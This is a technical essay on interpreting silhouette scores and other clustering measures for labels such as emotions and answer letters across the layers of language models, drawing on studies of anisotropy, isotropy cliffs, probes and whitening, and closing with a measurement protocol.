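Hidden states can grow longer with depth. Uniform growth doesn't affect the Euclidean silhouette, but the score can fall if some texts' vectors grow more than others. Suppose the vectors for frightened messages all point in one direction and those for sad messages all point in another, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two directions and an average vector length of 10. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 1, the Euclidean silhouette is about 0.70. If the standard deviation is 3, the score is about 0.31, even though the directions are the same. A silhouette that uses cosine distance is 1 in both cases.

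Growth can also be concentrated in a few dimensions. Hämmerl and colleagues split the cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ into one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

In XLM-R, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 0.77 of the average similarity of 0.92 at layer 8, and 0.89 of 0.99 at the output. Its average value was -15.2 at layer 8 and 17.9 at the output. Removing dominant dimensions improved searches for a sentence's translation.

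A dimension with nearly the same value in every text adds only a shared offset, so it can dominate cosine similarity without affecting clusters much. It makes the clusters less distinct only if its value varies between texts for reasons unrelated to the label. Judging whether a dominant dimension matters for a silhouette curve therefore requires its variance at each layer as well as its average.

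The final RMSNorm discards each vector's length, which could sharpen the clusters, but it also multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, which can make a minor dimension dominant. In the two-axis example, the silhouette is 0.55 when the unrelated axis has a standard deviation of 0.5. A factor of 6 on that axis raises its standard deviation to 3 and lowers the silhouette to 0.09. Real factors can be much larger, as in the Gemma 2 models. Whether they amplify or suppress emotion depends on the model, and a researcher can find out by scoring the last hidden state before and after the normalisation.

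### Separable early, aligned with the output later

A model can fail to name the right class even when its hidden states separate the classes. If the unembedding columns for "positive" and "negative" are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the model prefers "positive" when $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h$ is above zero, where $h$ is the hidden state, so the two classes must differ along $u_A - u_B$. In the two-axis example, one direction sorts 98% of the messages correctly, but a readout direction at 45 degrees to the emotion axis would sort only 63%.

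Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, turned this into a theorem. For a direction $w$, let $S(w)$ be the share of texts that fall on the correct side of a boundary at right angles to $w$. For two labels,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \max_w S(w)$$

The two sides are equal if the best direction is $u_A - u_B$ and no other token scores higher than both labels. Yang and colleagues call the right-hand side separability and estimate it with a logistic classifier on held-out texts. Their measures of alignment include the share of the hidden states' variance along $u_A - u_B$ and the accuracy of the logit lens.

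The experiments covered seven Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on six tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The prompts usually contained eight solved examples. In Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low until separability stopped rising, then increased sharply. On the film reviews, the main directions of variation did not point to the token "negative" at layer 20 of 80, but at layer 21 it was the second most probable token.

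Without solved examples, separability was almost as high, but alignment hardly rose and the model's answers were far less accurate. A model can thus separate positive from negative reviews without reliably outputting the correct label.

Yang and colleagues also switched off two types of attention head. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them, here the labels of the solved examples. Switching off the strongest tenth of the previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 33.1% and substantially reduced separability. Switching off the strongest tenth of the induction heads lowered accuracy to 2.5% but hardly changed separability. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by less than two points. Separability and alignment therefore depend on largely different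 parts of the model.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the layer comparison in Llama-3-8B with film reviews, news topics and types of question. Separability peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment sharpened only in the final ones. Alignment rose later than Yang and colleagues saw in Llama2-70B, but the two studies measured it differently. Choraria and colleagues used the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the correct label's unembedding vector. A shared offset can keep that similarity low at any layer, but it does not affect the share of variance, which Yang and colleagues used. The replication is therefore better evidence for the order of the two stages than for the depth at which either occurs.

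Neither study measured silhouettes, but the way alignment develops suggests how clusters could weaken. After the surge, most layers of Llama2-70B kept directions related to the label and filtered out others. In the last few layers, the model instead filtered out label-related directions and brought back unrelated ones, and its accuracy under the logit lens fell slightly. This is close to the two-axis example, and it happened even though the label was the next token. Yang and colleagues connect this reversal to earlier work in which late layers encoded frequent but uninformative tokens.

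They also tested directly whether unrelated variation obscures the labels. They kept only the ten directions in which the hidden states varied most, then applied the unembedding. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in some layers, mostly soon after the surge began, so the unrelated variation had been hiding labels that the hidden states already contained. However, the gain was in the middle of the network, where accuracy was rising anyway, so it doesn't explain a decline at the end.

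### A sharp transition in multiple-choice questions

In *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026), clusters appear just as the hidden states become more anisotropic. Coskun and colleagues tested five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four prompt formats, with zero, two or four solved examples, and recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer.

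They measured isotropy, the opposite of anisotropy, with IsoScore, which compares the variances along the $n$ principal directions. If $\hat{v}$ is the list of these variances, rescaled to length $\sqrt{n}$, its distance from a perfectly even list is

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert \hat{v} - \mathbf{1} \rVert}{\sqrt{2(n - \sqrt{n})}}$$

Coskun and colleagues convert $\delta$ into IsoScore, which is 1 if the variance is spread evenly across directions and 0 if it all lies in one direction. An offset shared by all the vectors can raise their average cosine similarity without changing their variance, so a layer can have both a high IsoScore and a high average cosine similarity.

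IsoScore was always very low, typically about 0.004 in early layers and 0.012 at its peak in the middle. It then dropped sharply from one layer to the next, which Coskun and colleagues call an isotropy cliff. At the same point, hidden states with the same answer letter began to cluster, and the CKA similarity between neighbouring layers dipped. The table shows the layers on either side of the cliff. The silhouette and ARI values are for answer letters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with four solved examples.

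| Model | Layers | Silhouette | ARI | Variance in the top ten components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 → 27 | -0.02 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.78 | 57% → 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 24 | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 38% → 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 17 | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 33% → 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 15 | -0.01 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 39% → 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 18 → 19 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 40% → 45% |

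The variance became more concentrated and the clusters improved, so anisotropy doesn't always harm clustering. Its effect depends on which directions the variance is concentrated in, and here those directions distinguished the answers. Logit lens accuracy in Qwen3-8B supports this, as it jumped from 33% at layer 23 to 96% at layer 24.

Steeper cliffs went with more accurate answers, with a rank correlation of -0.84 between the change in the logarithm of IsoScore and accuracy across all models and settings. Much of this correlation may come from differences between the question sets, since hard questions produce both low accuracy and no cliff. Within ARC-Easy alone, the published values give a rank correlation of about -0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and about 0.1 for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy there hardly varies. Models can also answer correctly without a cliff. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest set, isotropy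 rose slightly between layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3-8B in all 12 settings, yet the model answered up to 51.5% of the questions correctly, far above chance.

### Removing the clusters

Coskun and colleagues then tried to prevent the cliff. They used 4,000 questions from another science set, OpenBookQA, to find the ten principal components with the most variance at one layer. They removed these components from that layer's hidden states while the model answered about 1,000 new questions. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the layers on either side of the cliff.

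| Model | Normal accuracy | Components removed before the cliff | Components removed after the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% |

Removal after the cliff eliminated the clusters in all five models. The ARI with the correct answers fell to about zero, and logit lens accuracy at that layer fell almost to chance. Final accuracy dropped by 15 to 38 points in four of the models.

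Qwen3-8B lost only 3 points. Its clusters were absent for several layers and reappeared around layer 28, about five layers later than normal, and logit lens accuracy returned to about 80%. So a model can have no clusters by answer at a given layer and still answer correctly. Coskun and colleagues leave open how it recovers. The answer may have survived in directions they didn't remove, or later attention layers may have retrieved it again from earlier tokens.

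They conclude that the cliff itself matters for accuracy. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the ten components they removed also carried the answer. The effect of removing the direction with the most variance depends on whether that direction carries the label. In the two-axis example, removing the wide unrelated axis raises the silhouette from 0.09 to 0.67. If the wide axis were the emotion axis, removing it would destroy the clusters and reduce a classifier to chance. The real models seem to have resembled the first case before the cliff, when removing ten components did little harm, and the second case after it. A better test would shrink the ten components instead of removing them, which would make the variance more even but keep the answer readable.

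### Which causes explain a late drop?

None of these experiments was designed to explain why clusters weaken near the output. *Isotropy Cliffs* explains how clusters appear, and the anisotropy studies mostly concern word and sentence similarity in older models. Still, some possible causes are easier to rule out than others.

In the seven-model GoEmotions study, agreement with the emotion labels peaked before the last layer. Longer vectors can't be the direct cause of the decline that followed, because Iyer and colleagues scaled every hidden state to length one before clustering. The final normalisation can't have started the decline either, though it could add to the drop at the last point. Dominant dimensions remain a plausible cause, since scaling to length one doesn't remove them, but none of these studies tracked their variance alongside a clustering score.

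The shift towards predicting the next token is the best-supported explanation. When Maheswaran and Desarkar asked for the emotion in a tweet, probes could read it much better at the last layer, but the study didn't measure clusters. Next-token prediction alone can't explain a late change in geometry, because all six Gemma 2 models predict the next token, yet the arrangement of emotion concepts hardly changes late in five of them.

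## What can a silhouette curve across layers show?

A silhouette curve shows how compact the labelled groups are at each layer relative to their distance from the nearest other group. It doesn't show why this changes between layers. Emotion labels can score below 0.1 even when a classifier separates them almost perfectly, and with scores this low, a bias of a few hundredths can change the shape of the curve.

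### When all distances become alike

Suppose texts about two emotions form clusters whose averages are 2 units apart along one axis, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The table uses the same root-mean-square approximation as the two-axis example.

| Directions in which texts vary | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
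| 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 7.07 | 7.35 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 45.25 | 45.30 | 0.001 |

In every row, a threshold on the one useful axis sorts about 98% of the texts correctly. Each extra direction adds the same amount to the squared distances within and between groups, so the two distances become almost equal.

In *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, Wang and Ye (2024) derive a general version of this from an older theorem about a fixed number of points drawn from one distribution. If the distances vary less and less relative to their mean as the number of dimensions grows, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest tends to 1. For any point, $b/a$ lies between $d_{\min}/d_{\max}$ and $d_{\max}/d_{\min}$, so it also tends to 1, and the silhouette tends to 0 however the points are grouped.

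The limit applies only partly to hidden states. Every layer has the same number of dimensions, so that number can't cause the silhouette to change across layers. But the number of directions in which texts vary (the intrinsic dimension) does change. For exam questions in Llama-3-8B, for example, it peaks near the middle layers. A lower silhouette there could simply mean that the texts differ in more ways.

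The silhouette score also doesn't have to fall to near zero in thousands of dimensions. If two classes differ by one standard deviation in every dimension, it is about 0.18 in both 10 and 4,096 dimensions. Wang and Ye simulated 1,000 points in 20 clusters with 50,000 features. When only 50 features were informative and the noise was high, scores such as the silhouette, computed on all the features, were a poor guide to which groupings matched the true clusters. They were a much better guide when another 10,000 features carried a weak signal. A low silhouette therefore suggests that the label affects few of the directions in which texts vary.

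### Groups that surround or touch each other

Because the silhouette uses average distances, it gives higher scores to round, compact groups. *DCSI* (Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann, 2025) compares it with other measures on small artificial datasets. The paper rescales the silhouette to run from 0 to 1, but the scores here are on the usual scale of −1 to 1. Two separate, interlocking half-moons score 0.34 and two nested circles score 0.16, compared with 0 for random labels. Two classes that touch along a straight border in a single even cloud score 0.36, slightly higher than the half-moons, even though only the half-moons have a clear gap between them.

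Both errors could affect emotional texts. If a layer arranged texts along a smooth gradient from unpleasant to pleasant, the labels "negative" and "positive" could have a fairly high silhouette with no gap between them. Neutral texts could also lie in the middle of the emotional ones. Suppose emotional comments are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and neutral comments are bunched at its centre. An emotional comment is then $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ from the other emotional comments on average, but only 1 from the neutral ones. Its silhouette is -0.21, even though its nearest neighbours are all emotional.

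Gauss and colleagues propose an index that doesn't favour round groups. They keep only the core points, which are those with enough nearby neighbours of their own class. They divide the smallest distance between core points of different classes by the longest link needed to connect the core points within a class. If this ratio is $q$, the index is $q/(1+q)$. The half-moons score 0.85 and the divided cloud scores 0.23.

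However, irrelevant dimensions also make this index unreliable. When the study added 2,000 irrelevant features to two nearby groups, both distances were about 17, and the index was 0.49. This value suggests moderate separation, but the density-based clustering algorithm whose success the index should predict had an ARI of 0. Replacing the silhouette with this index would not solve the problem for hidden states with thousands of dimensions.

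### Rare classes and near-synonyms

An ordinary average silhouette gives each text the same weight, so common labels dominate it. In the seven-model GoEmotions study, 35% of the comments are neutral and 0.1% express grief. If the silhouette of every grief comment fell from 0.5 to -0.5, the average would fall by 0.001. If the silhouette of every neutral comment fell by 0.05, the average would fall by 0.018.

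Silhouette scores can be averaged over all points, as Rousseeuw does, or within each label first and then across labels, as Wang and Ye do. Two papers can therefore report different quantities under the same name. The second method gives grief the same weight as neutral, but it is noisier because one of its 28 label averages comes from only 39 comments.

In *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how group sizes affect the silhouette score in simulated networks. They divided the nodes of each network into 2 to 20 clusters and chose the number with the highest score. In networks with half of the possible links within groups and a tenth of those between groups, this method found the right number in every run when the groups were equal in size, but failed in every run when one group contained 65% or 80% of the nodes. Merging small groups usually raised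 the score.

This failure doesn't directly apply to a curve for human labels, because the researcher doesn't choose the number of groups at each layer. The networks also had many missing links, whereas any two hidden states have a distance. The closest simulations are the fully connected networks, where Teng and colleagues recovered even very unequal groups perfectly if links within groups clearly differed in strength from links between groups. When these strengths overlapped, the silhouette was often highest with too few groups. Emotion labels overlap heavily, so this bias is a concern when researchers use the silhouette to choose the number of k-means groups.

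Near-synonymous labels cause a different problem, because the silhouette uses only the nearest other group. Suppose fear comments are on average 2 units from each other, 2.2 from nervousness comments and 6 from joy comments. Their silhouette is about 0.09. If the distance to nervousness falls to 2 at a later layer and the distance to joy rises to 12, while the distance among fear comments stays at 2, the silhouette drops to 0 even though fear is twice as far from joy. Computing $b$ only over labels from other emotion families would show whether a decline comes from near-synonyms.

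Taking the minimum over many groups also biases the score downwards. With random labels, a text has the same expected distance from every group, but in a finite sample some other group will be slightly closer than its own by chance. If there are 28 groups of 40 texts and distances vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 20%, random labels give a score of about -0.06. With two groups, the score is about 0. The bias grows with the variation in distances, so it can differ between layers even if the labels stay the same.

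### Comparing one layer with another

A silhouette curve compares scores from different spaces, one for each layer. Wang and Ye prove that such comparisons can mislead when the groups also change. They consider several neural networks, each with its own representation of the data and its own grouping, which researchers often score in that same representation. Suppose one grouping matches the true classes at least as well as another. Even if the score ranks groupings perfectly within each representation, the probability that the first grouping scores at least as high as the second does not approach 1 as the dataset grows.

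The theorem assumes that changing the representation can affect the score more than changing the grouping does. For example, a network that places its groups far apart but assigns a few borderline points wrongly can have a higher silhouette than one that assigns every point correctly but leaves the groups closer together.

This applies to k-means groups recomputed at each layer, so a researcher who uses them also needs AMI or another comparison with the labels. With human labels, the grouping is the same at every layer, so a change in the score can come only from the geometry. The curve is then a fair description of that geometry, but we can't tell from it which of the changes above is responsible.

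### Emotion or wording?

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) is a good example of how far silhouettes and probes can disagree. Keeman asked whether language models represent emotions or merely detect emotion words, and used two sets of texts about the same eight emotions. The keyword-rich set has 80 descriptions from crowd-enVENT, with phrases such as "I was devastated". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the other 96 texts himself without emotion words. One conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so that topic and emotion don't coincide.

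He tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The prompt contained two solved examples, and he read the hidden state at the colon after "Answer". Linear probes for the eight emotions had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on the keyword-rich texts and 0.933 to 0.989 on the keyword-free ones. Probes trained on one set of texts also worked on the other, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.96.

Distinguishing emotional from neutral texts was even easier. Without keywords, the AUROC was at least 0.999, and it reached this ceiling within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested it on 24 vivid but neutral passages in the tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The probe classified none of them as emotional.

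For each model, Keeman computed one silhouette with the emotions as labels and another with the two sets as labels, and the silhouettes look very different.

| Model | Layer where the keyword-rich probe peaked | Emotion silhouette | Set silhouette | AUROC without keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 12 of 16 | 0.042 | 0.108 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 11 of 16 | 0.040 | 0.129 | 0.933 |
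| Llama-3-8B, base | 18 of 32 | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 32 of 32 | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 33 of 42 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 22 of 42 | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.987 |

In four of the six models, texts clustered more by set than by emotion. Instruction tuning reversed the order in Llama-3-8B but had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-9B. Neither kind of grouping is strong, since all the emotion silhouette scores are below 0.1 and the highest set score is 0.133. Tuning roughly doubled the emotion score in Llama-3-8B and more than halved it in Gemma-2-9B, but the AUROC without keywords changed by less than 0.01 in both.

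The comparison between emotions and sets isn't quite fair, because there are eight emotions but only two sets. With about 22 texts per emotion and distances that vary by 20%, random emotion labels would score about -0.06 and random set labels about 0. That difference is nearly as large as the gaps of 0.066 to 0.095 in the four models where the set score is higher. Keeman reports no baseline with shuffled labels, so we can't tell how much of each gap would remain after correcting for this bias.

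The reversal may also reflect depth instead of instruction tuning. Keeman measured the geometry at each model's peak probing layer. If these are the layers in the table, he compared layer 18 of the base Llama-3-8B with the last layer of the tuned version. The two models with higher emotion scores are also the two he measured at the greatest relative depth, 1.00 and 0.79. With six models, this would happen by chance one time in 15. We would also expect higher emotion scores in the last layers, because the prompt asks for an emotion and those layers prepare the answer. The keyword-rich probes were almost perfect in all six models, so tiny differences determined which layer counted as the peak. A silhouette curve across layers for both versions of each model would separate the effect of tuning from that of depth.

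Besides their keywords, the sets differ in style and probably length, because crowdworkers wrote one and a psychologist wrote the other. Biologists have a similar problem when they combine cells from different experimental batches and want them to group by biology rather than by batch. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, conclude that silhouette-based scores can't reliably measure whether batch effects have been removed or whether biological differences have been preserved.

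Comparing keyword-rich texts with keyword-free ones is less affected by such differences. In the tuned Llama-3-8B, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.887 for texts that shared an emotion and 0.780 for texts that didn't. In the other models, these two averages differed by about 0.02 at most. Keeman also tested whether each emotion's keyword-free texts cluster across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction, but he estimates that they had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size he observed.

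Keeman's interventions are harder to interpret than his probes. He copied activations from keyword-rich texts into runs on keyword-free texts about a different emotion and reports success for all 17 pairs. He concludes that the copied activations carry only a general signal that the text is emotional. But he defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied text, so success would mean that the activations carried that specific emotion. The original predictions for each pair would show which interpretation is correct.

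### Distances that grow with the vectors

A rising curve can be as misleading as a falling one. The distance between two class means grows when the hidden states grow, even if the classes are no better separated. In base Gemma 2 27B, hidden states are about 46 times as long at the last layer as at the first, so uniform growth alone would make the distance between the means for fear and sadness about 46 times as large.

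The distance between two cluster averages can rise while separation gets worse. Suppose the averages are 2 units apart at one layer, and individual texts scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1. At a later layer, the averages are 10 units apart and the standard deviation is 10. The distance has grown fivefold, but relative to the scatter it has halved.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use an unnormalised distance of this kind to study whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. They take the hidden states at the markers that open and close the model's written reasoning and subtract one from the other at each layer. If $V_{\text{succ}}^{(l)}$ and $V_{\text{fail}}^{(l)}$ are the averages of these differences for correct and incorrect solutions at layer $l$, the measure is

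$$d^{(l)} = \lVert V_{\text{succ}}^{(l)} - V_{\text{fail}}^{(l)} \rVert$$

In Liang and colleagues' three models, which have about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this distance tends to rise with depth and usually peaks in the final layers. They conclude that deeper layers encode correctness more clearly. But they don't divide the distance by the vectors' length or by the spread within each class, and they don't report how either changes with depth. The rise could therefore come partly or entirely from longer vectors.

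Their two-dimensional plots offer some independent support. Correct and incorrect solutions overlap in early layers and form compact groups in the final ones. Uniform growth would not produce this change. Dividing $d^{(l)}$ by the spread within each class, as Henry does for concepts, would show whether the plots and the curve agree.

The same issue affects the method that Liang and colleagues built on these averages. It labels a new solution as correct if its hidden-state differences lie closer to the average for correct solutions, using the mean Euclidean distance over all layers, so layers with long vectors dominate. The method still shows that hidden states contain information about correctness. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it classified 80.9% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "incorrect". For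 the 4-billion-parameter model, it classified 81.1% correctly, hardly better than the 79.2% for always answering "correct".

### Which measure supports which claim?

The table lists claims that researchers might want to make about a layer or a change between layers.

| Claim | Measures that can support it | Measures that can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts form compact groups by label | Silhouette for the labels, compared with shuffled labels | Probe accuracy, maps of averages, two-dimensional plots |
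| The label can be read out | Probe on held-out texts, compared with a control task | A low silhouette or AMI, which doesn't rule it out |
| Relations between concepts are preserved | RSA or neighbour overlap on the concept averages | Silhouette for single texts, probe accuracy |
| Separation grows with depth | Distance between class means divided by the spread, at every layer | Unnormalised distance between class means |
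| The model uses the distinction | Patching or removing a direction and measuring the effect on the output | Any measurement that leaves the hidden states unchanged |

Keeman's probes support the claim that emotions can be read out without keywords, but his silhouette scores give little evidence that texts form compact groups by emotion.

### A protocol for a silhouette curve

A curve is much more informative if the researcher takes the following steps.

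1. Divide the texts into two parts, keeping texts from the same author, story or conversation together. Use one part to choose the best layer and every setting. Compare that layer with the last one on the other part.
2. At every layer, compute the silhouette for the real labels, both overall and for each label. Then shuffle the labels many times without changing the class sizes, and report how far the real score lies above the shuffled average. The distances stay the same, so this needs little extra computing.
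3. Resample the texts to get intervals, using the same resample at every layer, so that there is an interval for the difference between layers as well as for each score.
4. Repeat the scores after centring the hidden states and again after whitening them.
5. Read the last token and an average over the text, with and without a prompt that asks for the label, because both choices strongly affected the GoEmotions results.
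6. Train a linear probe at every layer, with a new penalty each time, and test it on held-out texts alongside a control task.
7. Include texts that express the same emotion in different wording. For a keyword-free text about fear, compute $a$ from its distances to keyword-rich texts about fear, and $b$ from its distances to keyword-rich texts about the nearest other emotion.

The usual bootstrap draws texts with replacement, so it often draws the same text twice. The two copies are at distance 0, which on average lowers $a$ by one part in $n$ for a class of $n$ texts. With 22 texts per emotion, as in *Whether, Not Which*, this raises the silhouette by about 0.04, which is as large as the score itself for four of Keeman's six emotions. Leaving out the distances between copies in step 3 corrects this.

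One objection to step 4 is that whitening can amplify noise or, in the extreme case, remove all structure. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, full whitening normally puts every pair of texts at exactly the same distance, so the silhouette is 0 for any labels. This would happen with Keeman's 176 texts in 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, so the disappearance of clusters after whitening would not be evidence about the model.

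Partial whitening avoids this. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $D$ the number of dimensions, the researcher can replace $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda \,\frac{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma}{D}\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\lambda = 0$ this is full whitening, and at $\lambda = 1$ it only rescales all the data by the same factor. Values in between shrink the widest directions without enlarging the narrowest ones as much. In the earlier example with 98 narrow axes, full whitening lowered the silhouette from 0.09 to 0.008, but partial whitening with $\lambda = 0.9$ raises it to 0.24.

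The researcher should choose $\lambda$ on the texts set aside for settings in step 1. Partial whitening is better for diagnosing a decline than for replacing the ordinary score. If a late decline disappears at moderate values of $\lambda$, a few wide directions unrelated to the label probably caused it. If the decline remains, the cause could be many small directions, curved groups or a real loss of readability. The probe from step 6 can help tell these apart.
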